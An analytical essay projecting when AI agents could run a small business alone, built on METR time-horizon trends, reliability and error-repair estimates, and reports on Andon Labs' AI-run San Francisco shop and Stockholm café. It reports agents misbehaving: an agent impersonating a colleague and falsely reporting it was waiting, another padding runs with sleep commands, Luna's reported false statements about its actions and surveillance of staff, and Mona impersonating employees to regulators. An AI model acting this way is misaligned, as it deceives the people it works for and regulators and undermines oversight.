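One hour of work a day might be enough to run a few vending machines, or a small web shop whose warehouse packs and posts the orders. Over 30 days that adds up to 30 hours, which is less than twice Mythos Preview's horizon, so the simplest case would have reached its target in early August 2026.

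But the hours here are probably the owner's, while METR's scale uses a newcomer's. If a newcomer takes 5 to 18 times as long as the owner, as on METR's own code, 30 hours of the owner's time would be 150 to 540 hours on METR's scale, removing most or all of the saving. The true ratio may be much lower, because a small shop is surely easier to learn than a large program and the owner can leave detailed instructions. Still, −2.5 looks like the optimistic end.

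Covering all 730 hours in a month would take more than four full-time employees. Some businesses have that much work, but an agent that waits all night for an email isn't doing a harder job than one that goes offline and answers it in the morning. Even when there is work at night, much of it is separate enquiries. The horizon an agent needs depends on the longest chain of decisions that affect each other, such as buying stock, pricing it and deciding what to reorder. A shop could have hundreds of hours of customer service while its longest chain takes only 30 hours.

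Under the 3,650-hour count, a faster agent qualifies later, because each doubling of speed also doubles the required horizon. But a shop has only as much work as its customers and suppliers give it, so an agent that finishes the day's orders by nine in the morning has done the same work as a person who finishes at five. The count would make sense for a business that can always use more connected work, such as a software company that keeps adding to one product.

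### How fast and how long agents really work

The factor of five is a guess that fits METR's description of agents as "several times faster" than people. Agents are faster because they take fewer actions, often write a program in one go, and have less to look up. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary a lot with the company hosting the model and with the setup. Its description excludes tasks that agents fail and is based mostly on programming.

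On harder work the advantage seems to fade. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that in METR's tests, agents often beat people on small, cheap tasks but fall behind as budgets and difficulty grow. METR's latest example is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, a figure it calls very uncertain. Six AI models tried to improve a version that people had already optimized heavily, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%, equivalent to 16 and 24 hours of human work. Because METR compared costs, this is only an indirect test of speed, but it doesn't support multiplying every hour of a month by five.

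*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides better evidence on whether agents work for as long as they are told to. It gave agents 222 tasks, each with an instruction to work for a stated period of between about a minute and 60 hours. It removed the tasks' usual time limits and timed each run externally. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 39%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 4%.

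Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed. When asked to spend 16 times longer on the same task, it worked 1.9 times longer, compared with 5 times for Sol and 12 times for Astra. When asked to work for the longest time tested on each task, it stopped early 89% of the time, typically about a third of the way through. Open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve, was an exception. On one optimization problem, Fable worked for 3.6, 12 and 61 minutes when asked to work for 10, 40 and 150 minutes.

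Astra's punctuality is less impressive than it looks, because some of its runs included idle time. Of the 158 runs whose transcripts Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, 14 contained an explicit command to sleep after the agent seemed to have finished. Agents also lose track of time when nothing in their records shows it. Sol's estimates of how long it had been working were typically five times further off without such cues. An agent running a shop has to notice that a delivery is four days late, so its scaffold should put a date on everything.

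The test provides little evidence about a whole month, since only four of the 222 tasks had requests longer than nine hours. It does suggest that an agent's hours online are a poor measure of its hours of work. Early stopping is also easy to deal with, because a scaffold can wake the agent every morning or whenever an email arrives. The month then becomes a series of short sessions, and the question is how reliable each one has to be.

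### A month of separate one-hour tasks

Suppose the month consists of 167 separate one-hour tasks. If all of them must succeed, and the owner wants an even chance of that, each task needs a success rate of:

p = 0.5^(1/167) = 99.6%

The 50% horizon this requires depends on which of the two failure curves is right. If the failure rate is constant, the required horizon is 167 hours, the same as for one long task, because dividing the same hours into separate jobs doesn't change the overall chance of failure.

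On the logistic curve, with the steepness that fits Mythos Preview, the required horizon is about 660 hours, because the curve gives agents a higher failure rate on tasks far below their horizon. An agent with a 167-hour horizon would have a 98.7% chance of completing each one-hour task, but only an 11% chance of completing all 167. Going from 167 to 660 hours takes two more doublings, or eight and a half months at 130 days per doubling.

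The gap is slightly smaller at the reference case's 80% success rate. Each task then has to succeed 99.87% of the time, which requires a 50% horizon of about 2,500 hours under the logistic curve. A single month-long task at 80% requires a 50% horizon of about 860 hours, so the separate tasks add 1.6 doublings instead of two.

It seems odd that 167 small jobs should be so much harder than one big one. The difference may arise partly because nobody has measured the curve well at 99.6%. Barry's version of the curve has a ceiling of 99.5%, so it never reaches the 99.6% target, and the chance of a perfect month would be at most 43%.

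Few businesses need a perfect month, though. Suppose a shop can survive five failures out of 167 tasks, but not six. Each task then needs a success rate of 96.6%, and the required horizon drops to 20 hours with a constant failure rate or 53 on the logistic curve. That is about three doublings shorter on either curve (slightly more on the logistic one). Whether a shop can survive five failures depends on which tasks fail, since five bulk orders for the wrong product could put it out of business, while five unanswered emails would lose it only a few customers.

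### What repairing errors would save

An agent can also notice a mistake and put it right before it does lasting damage. Let *s* be the share of failed tasks that the agent later repairs. The chance of a month with no lasting failure in *n* tasks is then:

chance of a clean month = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − s))^n

With 167 tasks and an even chance, the product (1 − p) × (1 − s) must be about 0.41%. An agent that repairs nothing can fail 0.41% of its tasks, while one that repairs half its failures can fail 0.83%. In doublings, the saving is approximately:

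doublings saved = log₂(1 / (1 − s)) / β

Here β is the steepness of the logistic curve, which is 0.84 for Mythos Preview. If the failure rate is constant, β drops out of the formula. Repairing half of all failures reduces the number of doublings needed by one if the failure rate is constant, and by 1.2 on the logistic curve.

Published repair rates vary. *ReflectPO* (2026) includes a test of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on two benchmarks that involve long exchanges and software tools. The model made errors in 79% of its runs on one and 96% on the other, and it later recovered from 19% of the faulty steps. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents on web tasks recovered from 66 of 201 errors (33%) without help. Recovery typically took two steps, but the slowest recovery on the web took 48. If an agent took that long to correct a wrong price, customers could place orders at that price in the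 meantime.

*LH-Bench* (2026) reports the highest error-correction rate. Across 96 runs in which coding agents turned visual designs into working web pages, the agents corrected 70% of 590 errors. They recovered more than 85% of the time when the software pointed to the fault, as a compiler does with a typing mistake, but 17% of the time when the only sign was an ambiguous configuration problem.

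The next table puts these rates into the model, for an even chance of a clean month.

| Share repaired | Evidence near it | Success needed per task | 50% horizon, constant rate / logistic | Doublings relative to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No repair | 99.6% | 167 / 660 hours | 0 / +2.0 |
| 19% | *ReflectPO*, small model | 99.5% | 136 / 515 hours | −0.3 / +1.6 |
| 33% | *When to Intervene?*, web tasks | 99.4% | 112 / 410 hours | −0.6 / +1.3 |
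| 70% | *LH-Bench*, all errors | 98.6% | 49 / 155 hours | −1.8 / −0.1 |
| 85% | *LH-Bench*, clear feedback | 97.2% | 25 / 68 hours | −2.8 / −1.3 |

On the logistic curve, an agent has to repair about 70% of its failures before the requirement drops back to that of a single month-long task. If task length doubles every 130 days, that repair rate makes the projected date about nine months earlier than it would be with no repair.

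These rates probably overstate how well agents fix their own failures. METR's success rates already include repairs made during a task, since an agent that breaks its code and then fixes it still passes. The *s* in the model should cover only failures that remain when a task ends and are fixed later in the month, such as a wrong price that the agent enters on Monday and notices on Thursday. Nobody seems to have measured that, so the published figures, which come from repairs within a run, are stand-ins.

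The other reason is that 71% of the errors in *LH-Bench* were failed tool calls, caused by problems such as a missing file or a refused permission, and these produce an error message. A rejected card payment does too, but selling below cost doesn't, because every order goes through normally. For mistakes that produce no message, the 17% rate may be the better guide, and it would leave the logistic requirement at about 530 hours.

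It isn't clear that better models will repair a larger share of their errors either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a comparison of three models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, corrected 27% of its own errors and the strongest only 17%. The strongest model made far fewer errors, and those left may have been harder to fix. The result is also old. But if *s* stays flat while horizons grow, all of the improvement has to come from making fewer errors.

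### Errors that pile up

The repair model assumes that earlier failures don't affect later tasks. In practice, one failure can make the next more likely, and Lee points out that tasks in real workplaces are often connected. For example, an agent that records a delivery twice will order too little stock a week later.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came two-thirds of a run later. In a 30-day month with the same proportions, the agent would make its mistake on the sixth day and the owner would see the result around the 26th. (Most of these runs were only a few dozen steps long, so the comparison is loose.)

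In 72% of the failed runs, the agents had evidence of the error before the run ended, and in 88% of those cases none of them acted on it. In one run, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent its last 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

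An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, and runs in which an agent fixed its mistake would mostly have succeeded, so this doesn't mean that agents never repair their errors. Another limitation is that a language model annotated the runs. The study is more useful for showing what would have helped. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Wang and colleagues add that a restored agent can repeat actions it has already taken in the outside world, including payments.

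Limited memory is a likely cause of errors accumulating over a month. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffold has to shorten or summarize the record of earlier work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* compared models given the full history with models given a shortened one, over the same number of steps. Each doubling in the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and by 50% with the shortened one. An agent running a business might similarly forget in week three what it promised a supplier in week one, and agents running shops in trials have forgotten rules.

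In the same experiments, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, so the error rate rose by a third. If a shop agent's error rate rose in that proportion over a month, its average would be about a sixth above the starting rate, and the requirement would grow by only 0.2 or 0.3 doublings. If the error rate doubled by the end of the month, the requirement would grow by 0.6 or 0.7 doublings, which would add about three months of waiting. Both increases are modest compared with the reduction from repair. However, these rough estimates extrapolate from runs of at most a few dozen steps, on artificial tasks and with older models, to a month that could contain thousands of steps.

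Much of this depends on the software around the model. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that this scaffold increasingly determines whether a system completes a long task, and that engineers have put more effort into adding agents than into improving any one agent's ability to correct itself. Before leaving, an owner could set up automatic checks, such as a nightly comparison of the sales records with the bank balance, or a second agent that reviews the first one's work. Neither breaks the rule against supervision. In Wang and colleagues' sample, independent reviewers and repeated checks against the outside world could have addressed most of the faults. A check that turns an unnoticed loss into an explicit error message could move a shop from the 17% repair rate towards the 85% one without any improvement in the model. The gap between those rates is about three doublings on the logistic curve.

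The reference case sets the operating-time term to zero, which treats the month as one connected 167-hour job. It adds no separate allowance for accumulating errors because a single long task already includes errors that build on each other. A shop with good automatic checks might need one to three fewer doublings, and a shop where every small mistake is fatal might need two more.

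## What dates follow, and which assumption moves them most?

With a value for every term, the projection formula gives a date for the reference case. Each row of the table adds one requirement to those above it, and all rows assume a doubling time of 130 days.

| What the agent must manage | Doublings added | Total | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month-long software job, with even odds | 3.4 | 3.4 | June 2027 |
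| The same job, with an 80% chance of success | 2.4 | 5.8 | April 2028 |
| The same amount of business work, with a tenfold domain penalty | 3.3 | 9.1 | June 2029 |
| A month of trading, counted as one connected 167-hour job | 0 | 9.1 | June 2029 |

Before rounding, the total is 9.07 doublings, which take 1,180 days from 7 April 2026 and end on 29 June 2029. The estimate isn't accurate to the day, or even the quarter. A precise date is useful mainly for seeing how far it moves when an assumption changes.

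By that date, an agent would have a 50% horizon of about 8,600 hours on METR's software tasks, meaning it would have even odds of finishing a programming project that takes a newcomer more than four years of full-time work. The longest tasks in METR's 2025 paper took 30 hours, so the reference case extends the trend to nearly 300 times that length.

The reference case also implies nearer milestones, which are easier to check. At 80% success, the horizon on business work would be 19 minutes in April 2026, an hour in mid-November 2026, an eight-hour working day in early December 2027 and a 40-hour week in early October 2028. The reference case implies 52 minutes for October 2026, while OpenAI's published success rates on its internal research tasks imply about 16 minutes. The two figures would match if a newcomer needed about three times as long as OpenAI's own researchers. On METR's own code,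 newcomers took at least five times as long as insiders, so the reference case doesn't look too optimistic on this evidence, at least if shop work is no harder for agents than AI research.

The 16-hour starting horizon drops out of the sum. The first row of the table climbs from 16 hours to 167, and the second adds the ratio of 16 hours to 3.1, so together they come to:

log₂(167 / 16) + log₂(16 / 3.1) = log₂(167 / 3.1) = 5.8 doublings

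At 80% reliability, the date depends on Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, not its 50% horizon, which METR could only give as "at least 16 hours". This only partly avoids the uncertainty in the 50% horizon, because both numbers come from the same fitted curve. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models solved more of its tasks. Its March correction reduced recent 50% horizons by at most 20%, and the same 20% cut to the 80% horizon would add six weeks to the reference case. If Alexander Barry's model is right and 80% horizons are twice as long as METR's, the date is February 2029. Using Moss's much shorter marginal horizon would make it August 2030.

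### A grid of dates

The next table applies three reliability thresholds, three domain penalties and three doubling times to a working month of 167 hours. The fastest doubling time is METR's fit to models since 2024, and the slowest is its fit to models since 2019.

| Reliability | Domain penalty | Doublings | 89 days | 130 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 3.4 | Feb 2027 | June 2027 | Jan 2028 |
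| 50% | 10 | 6.7 | Nov 2027 | Aug 2028 | Nov 2029 |
| 50% | 100 | 10.0 | Sept 2028 | Oct 2029 | Aug 2031 |
| 80% | None | 5.8 | Aug 2027 | Apr 2028 | May 2029 |
| 80% | 10 | 9.1 | June 2028 | **June 2029** | Feb 2031 |
| 80% | 100 | 12.4 | Apr 2029 | Sept 2030 | Nov 2032 |
| 99% | None | 11.2 | Dec 2028 | Apr 2030 | Apr 2032 |
| 99% | 10 | 14.6 | Oct 2029 | June 2031 | Jan 2034 |
| 99% | 100 | 17.9 | Aug 2030 | Aug 2032 | Nov 2035 |

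The 27 dates run from February 2027 to November 2035, and 15 of them fall from 2028 to 2030. The combinations aren't equally likely, so that count isn't a probability. The 99% rows are less reliable than the rest because they use a part of the success curve that nobody has measured well.

Very different assumptions can lead to nearly the same date. The projected date is late 2029 for 50% reliability with a hundredfold penalty and 130-day doublings, for 50% reliability with a tenfold penalty and 196-day doublings, and for 99% reliability with a tenfold penalty and 89-day doublings. Two people who both expect an agent to run a business by the end of 2029 may therefore disagree about all three assumptions and about what "run a business" means.

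### One assumption at a time

To compare the assumptions, the next table moves each one across its full range and holds the others at their reference values.

| Assumption | Range | Earliest date | Latest date | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 89 to 196 days | June 2028 | Feb 2031 | 32 months |
| Reliability | 50% to 99% | Aug 2028 | June 2031 | 34 months |
| Domain penalty | 1 to 100 | Apr 2028 | Sept 2030 | 28 months |
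| Human work in the month | 30 to 3,650 hours | Aug 2028 | Jan 2031 | 30 months |

Each range is roughly two and a half years wide, so no single assumption dominates. Reliability moves the dates slightly more than the other assumptions, but a small change to any of the ranges could reorder the list.

The date is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the other assumptions, even where the resulting date ranges are equally wide. Increasing the doubling time by less than a third, from 130 days to 170, delays the date by a year. At 130 days per doubling, a year is 2.8 doublings, or a factor of seven, so the same delay would take a penalty of 70 instead of 10, or a month containing about 1,170 hours of work instead of 167. Raising the reliability threshold from 80% to 95% would delay the date by nearly a year.

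For a given percentage error, the doubling time matters far more than the penalty or the hours. But researchers have narrowed it down much better, so it doesn't dominate the table. The longest doubling time is 2.2 times the shortest, while the largest penalty is 100 times the smallest and the longest month is more than 120 times the shortest.

The assumptions are also uncertain for different reasons. The owner chooses the reliability threshold, and can do so by working out what a failed month would cost. The owner could also measure the hours for their own business, using a timesheet and a new employee. But they have no way to look up the penalty or the future doubling time.

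Some of the extreme values are also implausible for an ordinary shop. Few shops have 3,650 hours of connected work in a month, and most can avoid the screen-clicking behind the hundredfold penalty. Narrower ranges give a different ranking.

| Assumption | Narrower range | Earliest date | Latest date | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 109 to 153 days | Dec 2028 | Jan 2030 | 13 months |
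| Reliability | 80% to 95% | June 2029 | June 2030 | 11 months |
| Domain penalty | 3.3 to 33 | Dec 2028 | Feb 2030 | 14 months |
| Human work in the month | 30 to 730 hours | Aug 2028 | Apr 2030 | 20 months |

Here 109 days is close to the 3.6 months that Faisal reports from METR's November update, and 153 days is the pace of 50% horizons on OpenAI's internal tasks. Reliability drops from first to last in the ranking, and the amount of work in the month now matters most. The ranking therefore depends partly on which values are plausible. In both tables, every assumption can move the date by about a year or more.

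If an owner has decided on 80% reliability and knows that the month contains 167 hours of work on METR's scale, the narrower ranges for the penalty and the doubling time give dates from the end of June 2028 to mid-October 2030. That range is probably about as precise as anyone can be at the moment, and it still leaves out errors in the starting point and any change in pace.

### All the requirements together

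A real business can differ from the reference case in every respect at once. The least demanding combination is 30 hours of work a month, no domain penalty and a 50% chance of success. It requires 0.9 doublings, so at 130 days per doubling, agents would reach it in early August 2026. The most demanding combination is 3,650 hours of work a month, a hundredfold domain penalty and 99% reliability. It requires 22.3 doublings, which would take until March 2034 at the same rate.

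Those dates are more than seven and a half years apart, while changing the doubling time in the reference case moves the date by less than three years. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets changes to three assumptions against a change to one. All three assumptions are also unlikely to be at their extremes together. If each of the three strictest values had an independent one-in-ten chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be one in a thousand.

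But they aren't independent, because risky businesses tend to be demanding in several ways. A small web shop whose warehouse packs the orders might need only 30 hours of work a month, even from a newcomer. With a penalty of 3.3 and 80% reliability, it needs 5.0 doublings, which gives a date of January 2028. An online pharmacy that answers customers day and night might need 730 hours of connected work, and its owner could reasonably demand 99% reliability. If all the rules it has to follow raise the penalty to 33, it needs 18.4 doublings, which gives a date of October 2032, nearly five years after the web shop with the same AI progress.

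The three requirements still move the date more than the doubling time does when both are varied over narrower ranges. Varying the requirements together gives dates from January 2028 to October 2031, a spread of 45 months. Varying the doubling time gives a spread of 13 months over its narrower range and 32 months over its full range.

This doesn't make the doubling time unimportant, because it multiplies the whole total while the other assumptions add to it. Going from 89 days to 196 adds 107 days for every doubling the job requires:

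difference in days = (196 − 89) × number of doublings

The choice of doubling time moves the date by three months for the least demanding combination, a year for the simplest case, 32 months for the reference case and six and a half years for the most demanding combination, from September 2031 to March 2038. It therefore matters little if agents are already nearly able to run a shop, but much more if the job needs another 15 or 20 doublings.

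Each extra doubling adds three months if growth is fast and more than six if it is slow, so stricter requirements delay the date more when progress is slow.

### Other starting points and a changing pace

All of these dates start from a measurement of one model, Mythos Preview, and that measurement could be badly off. If the model's 80% horizon has the same proportional uncertainty as its 50% horizon (8.5 to 55 hours), the reference case falls between November 2028 and October 2029.

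Starting from the press figure for GPT-6 Astra, "about a work week", barely changes the result. Reading that as a 40-hour horizon on 3 September 2026, with the same gap between the 50% and 80% horizons as for Mythos Preview, gives early June 2029. Reading it as 35 hours gives the start of July, and 50 hours gives late April.

A fitted line gives a later date than the reference case. On the faster of Malo and colleagues' two trends, agents reach a work-month at 80% success in September 2028. With their 129-day doubling time, a tenfold penalty adds 14 months, moving the date to November 2029, about five months after the reference case. On their slower trend, agents reach the same point in August 2030, and the penalty moves that to the summer of 2032 if doublings take about seven months. Most of the difference between the two trends comes from their doubling times, and only a little from their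 starting points.

Whether doublings speed up or slow down moves the date about as much as the choice of doubling time. The reference case date is June 2028 if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and February 2031 if each takes 10% more. Constant doubling times of 89 and 196 days happen to give the same two months.

A sudden slowdown could move the date as much. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's January figures, estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 110 days), up from about threefold (doubling every 230 days) before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing spending. If the fast pace continues throughout, the reference case arrives at the end of December 2028. If the slow pace returns at the start of 2028, the date moves to the end of January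 2030, and if it returns at the start of 2027, to March 2031.

The slowdown hadn't arrived by the autumn of 2026, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is almost exactly the fast pace. Whether it comes later depends on what caused the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. If they are right, the pace should ease when spending can no longer speed up. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI itself, and The Indian Express quotes it as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". That would point towards shorter doubling times.

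Imas and Garicano don't settle how much of the gain came from AI, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Neither gives much reason to expect the pace to stay the same, and assuming a constant 130 days is a compromise between them.

### Difficulties counted twice

The reference case adds 2.4 doublings for reliability and 3.3 for the domain penalty, but the two can overlap. For example, an unclear customer request makes a business task harder than a software task, which the penalty covers, and also makes the agent's results less reliable. Whether the total counts that difficulty twice depends on the success rate used to measure the penalty.

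On the 130-day line, for example, the software horizons for October 2026 are 44 hours at 50% success and 8.6 hours at 80%, compared with about 2.2 hours and 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks. Allowing for rounding, the gap between 44 hours and 16 minutes is 7.3 doublings, whether a calculation changes the success rate or the type of task first. Going from 50% to 80% success on software accounts for 2.4 doublings, and then switching to OpenAI's tasks accounts for 5.0. If the calculation switches to OpenAI's tasks first, that step accounts for 4.3 doublings, and going to 80% success accounts for 3.0.

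Mixing the routes gives the wrong date. Combining the penalty at 80% with the reliability step from real work gives 8.0 doublings, which adds about three months too many at 130 days per doubling. A worse mistake would be to treat the 160-fold gap between the 44-hour software horizon and the 16-minute one as the penalty, then add another 2.4 doublings for reliability. This would count the whole reliability term twice and make the date ten months too late.

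The tenfold penalty is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, so it isn't tied to any one success rate. If it already included the whole step from 50% to 80%, removing the overlap would bring the reference case forward to August 2028, the most this error could move it. That would leave only a twofold penalty for business work itself, less than the 3.3 that remains for OpenAI's tasks after Naam's full allowance for newcomers, so full overlap seems unlikely. If half the reliability term overlaps, the date is late January 2029.

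The date could also be too early. Success fell more gradually with task length on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's, so going from 50% to 80% success took 3.0 doublings instead of 2.4. If a tenfold penalty is right at 50% success and shops follow OpenAI's curve, the reference case moves to September 2029. At a 99% threshold, the two curves differ by 2.2 doublings, or nine months. OpenAI's curve is based on only two groups of tasks from one company, so it is a weak reason to change the projection, but it shows that overlap won't always make the date too late.

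Adjusting for newcomers can also lead to double counting, and the error may be larger. The 33-fold penalty from OpenAI's tasks already includes the difference between an insider and a newcomer. If someone applies that penalty and also multiplies the owner's hours by 5 to 18 to put them on METR's scale, the second adjustment counts the difference again and adds 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 10 to 18 months.

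The operating-time term can also partly overlap with the penalty. A penalty based on METR's messiness ratings already allows for some irreversible mistakes, so adding two more doublings for a shop where every small mistake is fatal could count those mistakes twice.

### A January 2029 estimate for month-long plans

A February 2026 analysis of the economics of AI agents projects that in January 2029, agents will have a 50% chance of carrying out a month-long plan on their own, counting a month as 160 hours of human work. That is five months before the reference case's date of June 2029, but the agreement is a coincidence.

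The analysis starts from a 50% horizon of five hours in February 2026 and doubles it every seven months. It reaches 160 hours after five doublings, or 35 months, in January 2029. It requires only a 50% chance of success and includes no domain penalty, so it is best compared with the simplest case, which gives June 2027, 19 months earlier. Replacing the seven-month doubling time with 130 days would move the January 2029 date to late November 2027, which accounts for 14 of those months. Starting from Mythos Preview would account for the other five.

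January 2029 also falls within the range METR forecast in 2025 for when AI agents could complete tasks that take a person a month, with a 50% success rate. This is weak confirmation, because that forecast also relied on a doubling time of about seven months.

Both are now out of date. The economic analysis projected a ten-hour horizon in September 2026 and a 40-hour one in November 2027. If the press figure for Astra is right, agents reached 40 hours 14 months early. Two more doublings, at the same seven months each, would bring the even-odds date forward to November 2027.

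The reference case's requirements would make the original estimate much later. On the analysis's Weibull curve, which has a falling failure rate (*k* = 0.7), going from 50% to 80% takes 2.3 doublings, almost the same as on METR's logistic curve. At seven months per doubling, this increase moves the date to the spring of 2030. A tenfold penalty then moves it to the spring of 2032, nearly three years after the reference case.

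A slump in AI investment would push the date back further. The analysis gives a 40 to 50% chance of a meaningful correction by the end of 2027, and includes a case in which the doubling time lengthens to 24 months starting in April 2027. In that case, the date for even odds moves from January 2029 to about 2033, before any adjustment for reliability or business work.

The analysis treats *k*, which sets the shape of the success curve, as the most important number to track. Yet its January 2029 date doesn't depend on *k*, because a task exactly as long as the 50% horizon has a 50% chance of success whatever the curve's shape. The shape matters at other odds, and the analysis is mainly about dangerous agents, for which a small chance of success may be enough. With *k* at 0.7, agents have a 10% chance of completing a month-long plan by July 2027. With *k* at 0.37, the value for people, they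 would have reached that 10% chance in April 2026.

A shop owner wants high odds of success, so a lower *k* has the opposite effect. For the same 50% horizon, raising the odds from 50% to 80% takes 4.4 doublings when *k* is 0.37, compared with 2.3 when it is 0.7. The lower *k* therefore delays an 80% date by about 15 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, or about nine months if it doubles every 130 days.

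The number of attempts also matters. The analysis treats setting up a freelance business as a 160-hour plan and gives an agent with a 40-hour horizon a 16% chance of completing it. With ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 83%. That is probably too high, because agents given the same task several times tend to repeat the same failure. It also applies only to someone who can afford up to nine failed businesses, so an owner with one shop still has a 16% chance.

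## Which dates do existing AI-run businesses already rule out?

Almost every projected date is still in the future, but the most lenient set of assumptions can be tested now. Assuming 30 hours of management a month, no domain penalty and a 50% chance of success, the projected date is late June 2026 if the doubling time is 89 days, early August if it is 130 days and early October if it is 196 days. If those assumptions are right, about half of the simple businesses run by a leading agent this autumn should be succeeding.

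Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents in the real world, has made the best-known attempts. Its agents have been running a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm since April 2026, and before that it worked with Anthropic on vending machines.

### A shop in San Francisco

Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account, gave an AI agent called Luna a debit card, and told it to turn a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened on 10 April, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). Luna chose the stock, set the prices, found contractors and hired two full-time workers. According to SFist, humans signed the lease and helped with permits, which co-founder Lukas Petersson said Luna sometimes struggled with. That help doesn't count as supervision if it came before the month being judged.

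Luna forgot to schedule anyone for opening day and had to get a worker to come in at the last minute. Later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026). Luna also ordered 1,000 disposable toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet, then put them on sale in the shop.

In August, Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier, but Andon Labs said the handbook "disappeared from Luna's memory" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). The lab's staff eventually told Luna to look for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. According to LobsterBlog, citing TIME, Luna first recommended a formal warning and chose dismissal only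 after a manager at the lab made clear that dismissal was the desired outcome. Humans then reviewed the decision and carried it out.

Accounts differ on how Luna had handled the lateness before then. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) describes months of warnings and extra training, while etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports 27 late arrivals without a warning.

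Fortune (2026) reports that Petersson describes the lab's businesses as having zero human "decision-makers". The dismissal doesn't fit that description, and it wasn't the only intervention. According to etailment, Andon Labs has stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour rules unless the employees watched out for them. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a monitoring system that alerts the lab when Luna breaks its instructions. These reports don't give the number or dates of the interventions, so the shop may have had some months without any.

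After about five months, the shop had taken in roughly $20,000, and its balance had fallen to $61,186. An agent that did nothing but pay five months' rent on an empty shop would have had $62,500 left.

The shop's finances are probably worse than even that balance suggests. The Observer reports that Luna estimated running costs of about $14,300 a month, or $71,500 over five months. But the revenue and the fall in the balance account for only $59,000 of spending, some of which must have gone on stock and fitting out the shop. Andon Labs formally employs the workers, so it may be paying some of the costs from another account.

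Andon Labs has to pay Anthropic about another $20,000 in fees for running the model, as much as the shop took in. That would also pay for a third full-time worker at $24 an hour, the top wage that Spider's Web reports.

Without a profit, the shop can't meet the standard of clean profit, but Luna's conduct would have put that in doubt anyway. Success reports that Luna paid women $2 an hour less than the man it hired. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), also lists false statements about what Luna had done and surveillance of employees. (Entries in the monitor don't represent the OECD's official views.)

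### A café in Stockholm

The café opened in mid-April with a budget of just over $21,000 and an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini. It took in about $4,700 in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Two unusual deals may account for more than a quarter of that. A customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

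By mid-May, less than $5,000 of the budget was left, though The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) notes that much of the money had gone to one-time setup costs.

Mona handled paperwork well but was bad at ordering supplies. It set up the electricity and internet and got a permit for outdoor seating, but it missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. It also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona buying 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, and *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports an order of 3,000 rubber gloves. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory for making Mona forget old orders.

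Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. The Observer reports that Mona used one employee's name to apply for an alcohol licence, on the assumption that officials would give priority to a human. An owner who wanted clean profit would probably consider the impersonation a serious breach.

By November, the Stockholm café run by an AI called Mona had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the model fees matched or exceeded its revenue, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. One reason, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, is that Mona stopped ordering fresh food over the summer after noticing that unsold pastries were going to waste. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, and lunchtime customers walked out.

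That kind of mistake is hard for an agent to notice because food waste, which it was trying to reduce, did fall. It resembles the silent errors that agents in *LH-Bench* rarely corrected.

The café is still open, but probably only because Andon Labs has put in more money. In May it had less than $5,000, two baristas to pay and few customers, so it could hardly have lasted until November on its own.

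### Vending machines

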